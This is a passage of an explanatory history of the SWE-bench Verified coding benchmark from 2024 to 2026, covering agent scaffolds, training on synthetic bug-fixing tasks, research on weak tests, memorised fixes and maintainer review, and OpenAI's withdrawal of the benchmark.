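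*Trae Agent* justifies its design by citing the decline of simpler selectors on Verified, then reports the design's success on the same 500 tasks. This is direct evidence, which the laboratories' announcements lack, that developers used the benchmark's test tasks to decide what to build. The selector may still be useful elsewhere, but the reported gain is probably somewhat larger than it would be on a fresh set of issues.

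The method was also expensive. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab spent about $2,300 to run CodeMonkeys on Verified, or $4.58 a task, and 60% of that went on generating edits. At least one of CodeMonkeys' ten candidates was correct for 69.8% of tasks, but the system submitted a correct one for only 57.4%. The group estimated that its selector had closed about half the gap between choosing at random and always choosing a correct candidate when there was one. When the group added patches from four other leaderboard systems to the pool, the share of tasks with at least one correct candidate rose to 80.8% and the score rose to 66.2%, compared with 62.8% for the best of the four.

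In June 2025 TRAE took first place again with 75.2%, this time using Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 alongside older models. Anthropic's own entry, a single Claude Opus 4 agent with a few general tools, had scored 73.2%. TRAE's system, which generated, filtered and voted on solutions, solved only ten more tasks.

### A hundred lines of Python

A month later, the team behind SWE-bench and SWE-agent released a much smaller agent, mini-SWE-agent. According to the SWE-bench website, it "scores 65% on SWE-bench Verified in 100 lines of Python". The record in January 2025 had been 64.6%, set by a system that wrote five patches for each task and used a model to break ties.

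The program keeps SWE-agent's loop of thought, command and result but drops its special commands and its check on edits. The model gets only a *shell*, the text window where programmers type commands, so it has to use the standard Linux search tools to find a function.

The SWE-agent researchers had tested almost this setup in early 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo with a plain shell solved at most 11.0% of Lite. Lite and Verified contain different tasks, but no plausible difference in difficulty explains a rise from 11.0% to 65%, so the models had become much better at using a computer.

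The SWE-bench team then used the hundred-line agent to compare models. On its website, the team now describes the "Bash Only" results, named after a common shell, as the default view of Verified. On the page *SWE-bench Verified*, it warns that scores from versions 1 and 2 of the agent are not necessarily comparable. Version 1 extracted the command from the model's written reply, while version 2 uses the structured format that newer models have for calling tools, and this difference could affect scores.

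Better models may have taken over work that the scaffolds had done. The table compares plain-shell scores with those from fuller scaffolds. The 2025 plain-shell figures come from Vals AI's page *SWE-bench Verified*, which uses mini-SWE-agent, and the others are the developers' own single-attempt results.

| Model | Plain shell | Fuller scaffold | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
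| GPT-4, on Lite (2024) | 11.0% | 28.3% (CodeR) | 17.3 | 19% |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | 69.0% | 74.9% (OpenAI's) | 5.9 | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Sep 2025) | 70.0% | 77.2% (Anthropic's) | 7.2 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | 76.4% | 80.9% (Anthropic's) | 4.5 | 19% |

The fuller scaffold added far fewer points in late 2025 than in 2024, but a model that already solves 70% of the tasks has fewer left to gain. The benefit hardly changed as a share of the tasks that the plain shell failed. This comparison is rough, because the companies may also have used different reasoning settings and prompts, and OpenAI left out 23 tasks, but it suggests that scaffolds still helped in 2025. They were no longer the main reason one system beat another, since moving to a newer model now added more points than rebuilding the scaffold.

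By 2026 it was unclear whether elaborate scaffolds still had any benefit. In Vals AI's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% with mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% with Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial programming agent. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with mini-SWE-agent, 76.4% with OpenAI's own Codex and 76.2% with an agent from the company Factory. The comparison is not quite like for like, because a commercial product has reasons to stop early that don't apply to a benchmark entry. Claude Code took just over two minutes and $0.67 per task, while mini-SWE-agent took more than nine minutes and $1.92. Codex was also much faster than mini-SWE-agent and cost about half as much. On 1 September 2026 the best score with mini-SWE-agent was 97.0%, by Claude Opus 5, so a better scaffold could add at most three percentage points.

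The loop lasted, as did the freedom to run code and react to the result, and the idea of trying several times. *SWE-Replay* (2026) still samples ten patches for each issue and picks one the way Agentless does, but it runs on mini-SWE-agent. To save money, it starts only the first attempt from scratch and starts the other nine from promising points in earlier attempts. Maps of the codebase, special search commands and scripted stages were optional, at least on these 500 tasks. A company with a much larger or more unusual codebase might still want them.

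### Training on tasks of the same form

Models got better at working in a shell through deliberate training. Researchers published several ways to do this during 2025, and the format of SWE-bench suited them well. Tests can automatically mark thousands of attempts at a task, so the task can produce training examples as easily as scores.

Some trained models entered the leaderboards as components of larger systems. The start-up Nebius trained one model to write patches and another to criticise them. AgentScope used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write patches and trained a small open model to choose among them. AgentScope scored 63.4%, and no other entry using Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher. Training a small model to do the whole job required more data.

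The original SWE-bench procedure could not easily supply them, because it discarded most pull requests and required a lot of installation work by hand. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, turned the procedure round. The group, which included several of SWE-bench's creators, installed each project once, in its current version, and then broke it in hundreds of different ways:

1. They started from the 5,000 most downloaded Python packages, kept those with at least 1,000 stars on GitHub, and removed all 12 projects in the SWE-bench test. SWE-agent installed each project and ran its tests, and a person spent about seven minutes checking the instructions. This produced 128 projects.
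2. They created bugs. A language model rewrote a function with a deliberate mistake, or wrote it afresh from its description and often got it wrong. A simple program deleted loops or swapped operators. Other bugs came from undoing an old pull request or from combining several smaller bugs.
3. They ran the project's tests on every broken version and kept those that made at least one passing test fail. About half did.
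4. A language model saw the bug, one of the failing tests and the error output, and wrote an issue in the style of a GitHub user.

The result was 50,137 tasks, which took $1,360 and about 20 hours of one researcher's time to create. The $1,360 covered issue descriptions for only 10,000 of the tasks, but each additional description cost less than three cents. Each project supplied about 390 tasks on average, whereas SWE-bench had needed a suitable historical fix for every task.

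To turn tasks into training data, Yang and colleagues had a strong model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempt 8,686 of them using SWE-agent. It made 17,906 attempts, and its patches passed the tests 36% of the time. The researchers discarded the failed attempts. They also kept at most three successful runs of each task, because too many easy examples made the trained model worse. This left 5,016 transcripts, each a full record of thoughts, commands and results. They then trained Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, a freely available model from Alibaba, to reproduce these transcripts.

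The Qwen model solved 6.8% of Verified before this training and 40.2% afterwards in a single attempt, the best result at the time for an open-weight model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its teacher model, scored 58.2% with the same scaffold. The Qwen model was trained on the whole process of finding, testing and correcting a fix, whereas SWE-Llama, trained two years earlier on finished patches, had solved less than 1% with realistic file selection.

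Some of what it learned had previously been part of the scaffold. In a smaller experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on similar transcripts tried to reproduce the bug in 379 of 500 runs, although no workflow required it to. When the training issues included the test code, Claude had less need to write a reproduction script, and the model trained on those transcripts tried to reproduce the bug in only 127 runs. Yang and colleagues attributed a drop in its score to this, but the score fell from 7.7% to 7.3%, well within the margin of error.

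The larger model had not learned all of its teacher's judgement. In more than a quarter of its runs, it repeated the same type of command at least ten times in a row, usually to page through a file. Those runs failed 89% of the time. Claude did this in fewer than 4% of its runs. The researchers found that simple changes to the scaffold could stop the repetition but did not seem to raise the score, which suggests that the model repeated commands because it was already stuck.

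SWE-smith uses tests to filter the demonstrations a model is trained on. Tests can also serve as a reward. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts the tasks, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that passed. It can discover methods that no teacher showed it. Yang and colleagues left reinforcement learning for later work. Meta's SWE-RL had used it to train Llama 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, and scored about 41% on Verified, but its reward measured how closely the text of the model's patch resembled that of the human one. A correct fix written differently would receive a low reward. Rewarding passed tests avoids this problem if the tests are good.

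Other groups soon applied the same approach. *Skywork-SWE* (2025) reported that a Qwen model of the same size scored 38.0% in one attempt and 47.0% when the system could try several times. The single-attempt scores kept rising as the group added transcripts. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) raised a newer Qwen model's score from 22.0% to 64.0%. That model's starting score was more than three times that of the model in SWE-smith, so some of the difference between their final scores comes from better underlying models.

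### Similar tasks and the test's own answers

Training on similar tasks is different from contamination, in which a model has trained on the test's own problems or fixes. A model that trains on thousands of other bugs, such as those in SWE-smith and its successors, learns something it can use again. This is no more dishonest than a student learning from practice problems. Cognition also checked for overlap with a later benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It reported in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that its training tasks shared no repositories with the benchmark.

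Leaving out the 12 test projects is only a partial safeguard, however, because it controls only what researchers add in the final training. The Qwen model and Claude had both already been trained on a large amount of public code. A low score before that final training does not rule out memorised fixes either, since a model that cannot operate an agent has no way to use them.

Developers can also train a model on older code from the project it will be tested on, without showing it the answers. Yang and colleagues tried this with SymPy. They took its code from just before January 2022, created 1,276 bugs in it and trained their model further on 700 transcripts of successful attempts at these tasks. They then tested the model on the 22 later SymPy tasks in Verified. Its success rate rose from 33.3% to 42.4%, and its performance on other projects fell only slightly. The gain amounts to about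 two more tasks solved, but their smaller model improved by a similar margin, from 13.6% to 21.2%.

This result could help a company that wants an agent for its own codebase, but it makes the benchmark's scores harder to interpret. Nearly half of the tasks in Verified come from Django, so a developer could train a model to be unusually good at Django, without showing it any test answers, and its headline score would rise by more than its general ability. Yang and colleagues avoided this in their main experiment and published their list of projects. Outsiders cannot check whether a laboratory has done the same if it does not describe its training tasks.

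By 2025, even researchers who kept their training projects separate were using Verified scores to help decide what a model learned. To find out which kinds of artificial bug a model learned most from, Yang and colleagues trained a small model on each kind and compared the results on Verified. The model trained on undone pull requests scored highest at 9.2%, followed by those trained on functions rewritten from their descriptions at 8.8%, mechanical changes at 8.6% and deliberate mistakes at 5.7%. The researchers had expected undone pull requests to do well because they most resemble SWE-bench's own tasks. They then collected more demonstrations of the top two kinds for the final model. This choice probably added little to its 40.2% score, because the gaps between the top three kinds were smaller than the margins of error.

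## What a passed test did and did not show (research from 2024 to 2026)

By 2025, developers were using SWE-bench Verified to choose scaffolds and training data as well as to advertise their results. This made sense only if a patch that passed the hidden tests had fixed the issue, and if a system that solved more of these tasks would also do better on other code. Between 2024 and 2026, several research groups checked both assumptions. They re-tested patches that had passed, looked for signs that models remembered the answers, tested systems on newer tasks, and asked maintainers whether they would accept the code.

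### Wrong patches that pass the tests

Developers write the tests used in SWE-bench to confirm that their own fixes work, so they have little reason to think of all the wrong ways someone else might try to fix the same bug. In one task from seaborn, a charting library, a function that fits a curve to data had to handle missing values. The original test used two lists that both had gaps. An IBM agent's patch removed the gaps from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then differed in length. The patch passed the test, but the program still stopped when only one list had a gap.

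Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*, were the first to check for such cases on a large scale. SWE-agent with GPT-4 had officially solved 286 of the 2,294 original tasks. The researchers kept the 251 whose logs showed that every test had passed, and three of them separately compared each patch with the gold patch. They judged 78 patches to be wrong, incomplete or in the wrong place, and rejected another 82 because the issue or the comments below it contained the solution. That left 91 acceptable patches and cut the score from 12.47% to 3.97%. One passage in the paper gives 5.49%, but 91 out of 2,294 is 3.97%.

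Wrong patches account for only 3.4 of the 8.5 points lost. Most of the rest comes from the leaked solutions, and Brand and Denain dispute that these are a flaw. They point out that people who report bugs often suggest a fix, and that many projects ask for one in their issue templates. A programmer who applies a good suggestion has still fixed the bug, although this is little evidence of whether they could have found the solution alone. Aleithan and colleagues found that 25 of the 112 SWE-agent patches that passed on Verified were wrong or incomplete. Removing only these lowers SWE-agent's score from 22.4% to 17.4%.

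Reading every patch by hand is slow, so *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests. The software showed the model the issue, the original tests and an outline of the project, and asked where new tests belonged and what they should contain. It then ran the new tests on the gold patch and on the agent's patch. If the results differed, two of the researchers examined the case. The team found 36 tasks with inadequate tests, including the seaborn one, and 26 of them were in Verified. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those 26 tasks, of which 92 were wrong.

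*UTBoost* also found a fault in the evaluation harness, which identifies passed tests from the text that a test run prints. Some Django tests print their name on one line and their result on the next, and the harness recorded comments such as "Regression for #9362" as test names. Correcting this changed the list of required tests for 271 of the 500 tasks and exposed 79 more wrong passes.

With both corrections, 11 of the 45 systems on the Verified leaderboard changed rank, as did 18 of 44 on Lite, but the changes in score were small. Amazon's agent had led Verified with 55.0% to devlo's 54.2%, and afterwards they tied at 53.6%. No other system in the top ten lost more than 1.2 points.

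The SWE-bench harness runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break something that another file tests and still pass. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's tests on the passing patches of three leading systems and found that 7.8% had broken something. Counting those patches as failures lowered the systems' scores by an average of 4.5 points. One agent had changed how Django encodes session data in an older format, and Django's existing decoder could no longer read the result. The 4.5-point drop is the firmest figure in this research because it rests on tests that the projects' own developers wrote.

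Wang and colleagues then had an AI model write tests to distinguish each passing patch from the gold patch. Almost 30% of the patches behaved differently from the gold patch in at least one situation. The researchers studied 77 of those that differed and found 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide on the other 51. They estimated that all these faults together had inflated scores by about six points. The large undecided group shows how often an issue does not specify the correct behaviour, even in tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had approved.

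The most aggressive re-test was *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), from a group led by the same researcher as *UTBoost*. The group first had GPT-5 write tests for any code near the fix that the existing tests never ran. GPT-5 then wrote *mutants*, plausible but wrong patches that passed every test so far, and added tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184, or almost 20%, of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 systems on Verified at the end of 2025.

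| Study | Systems checked | Method | Top system's score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Bench+* | 1 | Researchers read each patch | 22.4% → 17.4% |
| *UTBoost* | 45 | AI-written tests and a corrected log reader | 55.0% → 53.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | 3 | All of the project's own tests | 62.2% → 57.0% |
| *SWE-ABS* | 30 | AI-written tests aimed at plausible wrong patches | 78.8% → 62.2% |

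The first row leaves out the leaked solutions. The studies cover different systems, but that is not the main reason their results differ. When *SWE-ABS* applied the *UTBoost* tests to its 30 systems, the average score fell by only 0.7 points, compared with 14.6 points under its own new tests.

It is harder to say how many of the patches that *SWE-ABS* rejected were wrong. One Django issue was a request to change how a command passes the database password to another program. The gold patch converts the password to text first, but 25 agents' patches did not. All 25 passed the original test because it used only a text password, then failed the new test, which used a number. A user with a numeric password in their settings would hit this bug, but the request, as *SWE-ABS* summarises it, did not include the conversion.

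Brand and Denain warn that new tests which only the gold patch can pass would make a task harder, or even impossible. The *SWE-ABS* researchers found this problem in 53 of the 500 tasks and rewrote their tests. If those tasks keep their original tests, the average fall is 11.2 points. The researchers also read 100 of the rejected patches and found faulty logic in 47 and missed cases in 35, so most of these rejections seem to reflect real defects. Tests from pull requests can also reject good patches, since they "can be overly strict", as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes.

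### Knowing the project and knowing the answer

A correct patch can be misleading evidence of ability if the model remembered it. Jimenez and colleagues had looked for this in 2023 by comparing older and newer tasks, but the models they tested solved too few of either to show much. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) designed a test that does not depend on solving the task. They gave a model the name of the project and the text of the issue, with no code and no list of files, and asked for the path of the file that needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in Verified.

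That figure means little by itself, because some issues mention the file and some paths are easy to guess. Liang and colleagues therefore gave ten models the same test on three other sets of Python tasks. The first contained tasks from the original SWE-bench that are outside Verified. The second contained issues from the same 12 projects, mostly from after the benchmark's collection date. The third came from seven other popular projects, including pandas, NumPy and PyTorch. The averages below come from the paper's charted results for each model.

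| Source of the tasks | Tasks | o3 | Average of ten models | Average where the issue gives no path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 67% | 59% |
| Other original SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 69% | 64% | 57% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 217 | 59% | 50% | 39% |
| Seven other projects | 245 | 55% | 50% | 37% |

The paper's summary compares the 76% with a best result of 53% outside SWE-bench's projects, although its chart shows one model reaching 56%.

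Someone who has worked on Django for years could read a complaint about a form's error message and name the right file without opening anything. That familiarity would help them just as much with a bug reported tomorrow, whereas remembering how somebody fixed a particular bug in 2019 would help only with that bug. Language models have read a great deal of Django's code, so they could do well on the file test through either familiarity or memory of particular fixes. If familiarity were the whole explanation, they should do about as well on new Django issues as on old ones.

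The average fell from 64% on the original tasks to 50% on newer issues from the same projects, and was also 50% on other projects. Liang and colleagues concluded that models remember particular tasks and also favour SWE-bench's projects. Their results support the first conclusion much better than the second. Newer issues may also be harder to trace to the right file, perhaps because files have moved since the model's training, so memory may not explain the whole 14-point drop.

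The file test is also weak evidence of how many tasks a model solved from memory, because an agent can usually find the file with a few searches and still has to write a working fix. Liang and colleagues tested whether models remembered the fixes themselves by showing them the lines of code just before each change, without the issue, and asking them to continue. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the tasks, compared with 12.1% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But many fixes are only a few lines long, and a good programmer could sometimes predict the next line. The researchers did not run this test on unfamiliar code, so it is unclear how many of the matches came from memory.

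In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on the score itself by disguising the code. Their software consistently renames a project's files, functions and classes, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. It also rewords the issue, reorders functions within files, and rewrites the code near the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same, including the bug. When the agent finishes, the software translates the agent's changes back and runs the usual tests.

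| Model | Original code | Disguised code |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |

The Gemini model attempted only the 300 tasks that had shown the strongest signs of leakage. For the other three models, the new names alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the issue lowered scores by two points at most. Agents also needed more steps, and over 80% of the extra steps were used to explore the project. In one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 and arrived at the same patch.

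The disguise might make code harder to understand, since the original names usually describe what things do. To check this, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks from after its release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise, and the disguise increased the number of steps by only 8%, compared with 76% on Verified. This is good evidence that the loss on Verified came from familiar code, although it covers only one model and few solved tasks. The models kept between 75% and 92% of their original scores, so they were not just reciting fixes. But a model might recognise an old bug under new names, so the experiment does not set an upper limit on what memory contributed.

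*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) notes that in some runs, agents could have looked up the fix instead of remembering it, because the supplied copies of the projects contained later versions of the code. SWE-bench's maintainers responded by removing those later versions.

### Old bugs in a few Python projects

Even without weak tests or memorization, Verified would measure a fairly small part of programming. In their review for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain found that five projects (Django, SymPy, Sphinx, matplotlib and scikit-learn) supplied over 80% of the tasks, while the five smallest supplied about 8%. Many of the issues are also old. The oldest date back about twelve years, and one from 2019 concerned moving Django projects from Python 2 to Python 3.

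Most of the tasks are small bug fixes. Brand and Denain cite an Amazon analysis that classes 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as *refactoring*, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Engineers at most companies also design new features and work on private code that no public model was trained on. Brand and Denain still considered Verified one of the best public tests of coding agents. They wrote that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models could fix small and medium issues in Python projects on their own.

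Their estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed extrapolates from the 40 tasks they checked by hand. If the tasks that all five leading systems had failed were invalid at the same rate as those 40, about 6% of the whole benchmark would be invalid. Assuming the same rate for tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved gives 10%. The estimate does not cover tests that are too easy to pass, so it does not conflict with the much larger numbers in *SWE-ABS*.

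By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached a score of 97.0%, which leaves only 15 failed tasks. If 25 to 50 tasks were flawed, the model must have passed at least ten of them, and perhaps more than thirty. It may have memorized the original fixes. Brand and Denain also used a deliberately strict standard. They counted one task as invalid because the issue mentioned only negative hours while the tests also covered negative minutes, though a careful programmer might well have handled both.

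### Scores on newer and different tasks

If Verified scores reflected general skill at fixing bugs, systems should do about as well on new bugs of similar difficulty. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), Zhang, He and colleagues built an updatable collection of recent issues. The best combination of agent and model solved 19.25% of these tasks, compared with 43.20% of Verified. The best combination solved 22.96% of the issues from SWE-bench's own projects and 18.89% of those from other projects, although the other projects were generally smaller and simpler. The researchers suggest that agents may have become too closely fitted to SWE-bench's projects.

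However, human screening might explain most of the difference between the two benchmarks. In 2024, OpenAI's selection of tasks for Verified was enough to double GPT-4o's score. A new collection without such screening will again contain vague issues and unfair tests. Screening is less likely to explain the four-point gap between familiar and unfamiliar projects, because both groups come from the same collection, but that gap is also much smaller.

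SWE-rebench is a leaderboard that regularly tests many models on recent tasks. In December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview solved 56.5% of the tasks, about 20 points below its Verified score at launch. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash Preview solved 57.6%. Flash had also scored higher than Pro in Google's own results on Verified, so the two models ranked in the same order on both benchmarks, although both scored lower on SWE-rebench.

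The February 2026 round used 57 tasks from issues posted in 46 projects between 2 January and 1 March, according to AI Productivity. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 64.4% and the open model GLM-5 with 62.8%. Leading models were then scoring around 80% on Verified, about 15 points higher. That gap is much smaller than the one in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, and some of it may again come from harder or less carefully screened tasks. The order of the top few models means little because each task was worth almost two points.

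There is less evidence about other programming languages. SWE-bench's *Multilingual Leaderboard* uses 300 tasks in nine languages, including Java, Go, PHP, Ruby and Rust but not Python. That is enough for an overall comparison, but only 12 of the tasks are in C++, so each one changes the C++ score by eight points. In the file-naming test by Liang and colleagues, o3 found the right file for only 30% of 75 C# tasks, although the projects and issues were about as long as those in Verified. Those projects were probably also less famous, so the language may not have been the main obstacle.

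SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks in several programming languages. At the end of 2025, the best system solved 45.89% of them, compared with 78.80% for the best system on Verified. Although Pro's tasks were harder, its tests were no better. *SWE-ABS* strengthened the tests for 150 Pro tasks, and scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than on Verified.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

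On a real project, a maintainer may still reject a change that passes the tests if the code is hard to follow, ignores the project's conventions or solves the problem in the wrong place. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the research group METR, measured how much this matters. METR paid four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 patches by AI agents. The patches covered 95 of Verified's 500 tasks and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

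The maintainers worked on GitHub, as usual, and did not know who had written each patch. They could accept a patch or ask for changes, and had to give their main reason for any rejection. METR removed leftover debugging files from the agents' patches and told the maintainers not to demand new tests, both of which helped the agents. The maintainers did not have the automatic checks that usually run on a pull request, but they knew the patches had passed an automated test.

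Reviewers can be inconsistent, and a project's standards change over the years, so METR mixed in 47 of the human-written gold patches, which the projects had originally accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rates were still 24 points lower on average than the models' benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. METR concluded that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. The Decoder reported this under the headline *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, which does not mention the human patches. Without the adjustment, the average gap is 35 points, but that includes the effect of strictness that the maintainers also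 applied to human patches.

Many rejections concerned style or the project's standards. In others, the maintainer found that the patch did not fix the issue or had broken other code, further confirming that SWE-bench's tests miss real faults. GPT-5's patches had noticeably worse code quality than those from Anthropic's models. The tests seem to have rarely rejected valid fixes. Maintainers also reviewed a small set of patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid fix for only one issue.

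METR also estimated the length of the tasks each model could complete half of the time, measured by how long they would take a person. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when the maintainers judged success. Both estimates are rough because few Verified tasks take a person more than an hour, but only a very large error would eliminate the difference.

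METR itself raised the strongest objection to reading this as a limit on the models. Each agent had one attempt and never saw the reviewer's comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after feedback. METR thought better instructions could resolve many of the complaints about quality. The agents also ran on Epoch AI's older scaffold, which Epoch AI replaced in February 2026. Scores then improved significantly, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*. METR guessed that a weaker scaffold would lower the test scores and the maintainers' ratings about equally.

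The size of the gap may also depend on who reviewed the code. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, and Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each. The gap remained about as large when METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable.

### Inflated scores, unreliable rankings and real progress

Critics have used these studies to argue that SWE-bench scores were too high, that the leaderboard put systems in the wrong order, and that the apparent progress was an illusion. The evidence for the first claim is strong. Running the projects' own tests lowered leading systems' scores by four to five points, and the strictest re-test lowered the top system's score by almost 17. Remembered fixes probably inflated scores further, at least for the models that Chen and colleagues tested. These effects overlap, because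 a model may remember a fix only partly and submit a patch that is also wrong, so adding them together would exaggerate the total. The maintainers' verdicts instead measure whether a project would accept a patch, which can need more work even if it fixes the bug.

The rankings were more reliable than the scores. *SWE-ABS* changed the position of all 30 systems it tested, and the leader dropped to fifth. But the top five had started within 2.4 points of one another, or 12 tasks, so small corrections could reorder them. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 means an identical order, so stronger systems mostly stayed ahead of weaker ones. Disguising the code also made GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.1 swap places, but DeepSeek's model stayed far ahead of both. A lead of one or two points on Verified was therefore poor evidence that one system was better, though a lead of twenty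 usually reflected a real difference.

The evidence suggests that the progress was real. SWE-agent with GPT-4 scored 22.4% on Verified, or 10.0% after Aleithan and colleagues removed the wrong patches and leaked solutions. At the end of 2025, the leading system scored 62.2% under the much stricter tests in *SWE-ABS*. *SWE-ABS* did not remove leaked or remembered solutions, so the two corrected scores are not strictly comparable. Leaks and memory would have to explain most of the 52-point difference to erase the improvement, but the models tested on disguised code lost between 6 and 14 points. Models released in late 2025 and early 2026 also solved more than half of SWE-rebench's recent tasks.

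The systems' rate of improvement is much less certain. Newer Claude models reproduced more of the original fixes word for word, so memory may have contributed more to their scores than to older models' scores. METR found that maintainers' acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

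## OpenAI withdraws Verified, then its replacement (2026)

By early 2026 the best score on Verified was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. It blamed the tasks in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published on 23 February 2026. OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had helped to make, and urged other developers to do the same.

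### The tasks that o3 kept failing

OpenAI used 64 separate runs of o3, its reasoning model from 2025, to pick out the 138 of the 500 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently examined each one, twice as many as in 2024. Another team checked every fault they reported.

They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). Of these, 49 had what OpenAI called *narrow* tests, which required a detail of the solution that was not specified in the issue. Another 26 had what it called *wide* tests, which checked for behaviour beyond what the issue described. The remaining seven had assorted faults.

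One narrow test comes from pylint, a program that looks for mistakes in Python code. A user complained that pyreverse, a pylint tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes, ignored *type hints*, which state what kind of value a variable should hold. The maintainers fixed this and put part of the work into a new helper function, `get_annotation`. Their test file imports that function by name, although the user's issue does not mention it. A model could fix the diagrams correctly and still fail because it gave its helper a different name, which makes the test file crash before it checks any diagrams. The filters used in 2023 were meant to remove tasks like this but missed this one, and three reviewers also let it through in 2024.

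The example of a wide test comes from SymPy. Its function `nthroot_mod` takes three numbers *a*, *n* and *p*, and looks for values of *x* such that *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. If *a* is a multiple of *p*, then *x* = 0 is a solution, but the function left it out. The repair for this user-reported bug is small, but the pull request behind the task fixed three issues and also extended the function to values of *p* that are not prime. Models are given only the issue about the missing zero, while the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing zero and failed on the other two issues.

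A model that failed all 82 flawed tasks could solve at most 418 of the 500, or 83.6%. The record was 80.9%, less than three points below that maximum. More than 82 tasks may have been flawed, because the engineers did not examine the 362 that o3 solved reliably. Several research groups had already documented tests that were too easy to pass, and an audit of failures is a poor way to find them.

But 83.6% was never a firm ceiling. OpenAI reported in the same post that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In June, R&D World (2026) listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6% and Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5%. Claude Opus 5, which failed only 15 tasks in September, must have passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have memorized what the hidden tests required, or inferred it from the project's conventions. The engineers may also have rejected some tasks that a very good programmer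 could solve.

### What the models remembered

OpenAI's main explanation was that models remembered relevant information from their training. It first noticed the problem in a Django task whose tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter had perhaps been added around version 4.1 or 4.2, and Django did introduce it in 4.1. An engineer working on the issue when it was new could not have known this. GPT-5.2 had apparently learned it from Django's release notes and may not have remembered the benchmark's answer, but knowing how the project later developed gives much the same advantage.

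OpenAI then had GPT-5 question the chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, the issue, the gold patch and the tests, and could reword its questions over up to 15 turns to draw out details. One model judged how much specific information the answers contained, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in the strongest cases. OpenAI published one strong case for each of the three models questioned.

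The Gemini example is the most convincing because the prompt contained only the identifier of a Django task about usernames that end in a line break. Gemini replied with details of the issue and the complete patch, including the correct line numbers.

The other two examples are weaker. GPT-5.2 received an identifier and most of an issue's title, which said that a Django login function "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". It produced the same new condition as the gold patch, including a check on the password that the hint did not mention. OpenAI described this as the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 placed the condition before Django looks for the login name under other labels, while the gold patch places it after. On a website that supplies the login name as an email address, GPT-5.2's version could prevent users from logging in.

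Claude's example concerns astropy, a package for astronomers. GPT-5 revealed in its question that the fix had stopped a certain automatic conversion, and asked Claude to quote the code involved. Claude reproduced a comment and the four lines below it word for word. Those lines were in astropy before the fix, which deleted them. The answer shows that Claude had memorised some of astropy's source code, but it is much weaker evidence that Claude had seen the fix.

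OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed to the benchmark" during training, but it did not publish the number of tasks with strong contamination or compare success rates on remembered and unremembered tasks. Three selected examples can show that models had seen some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores. The later experiment with disguised code is better evidence of that effect.

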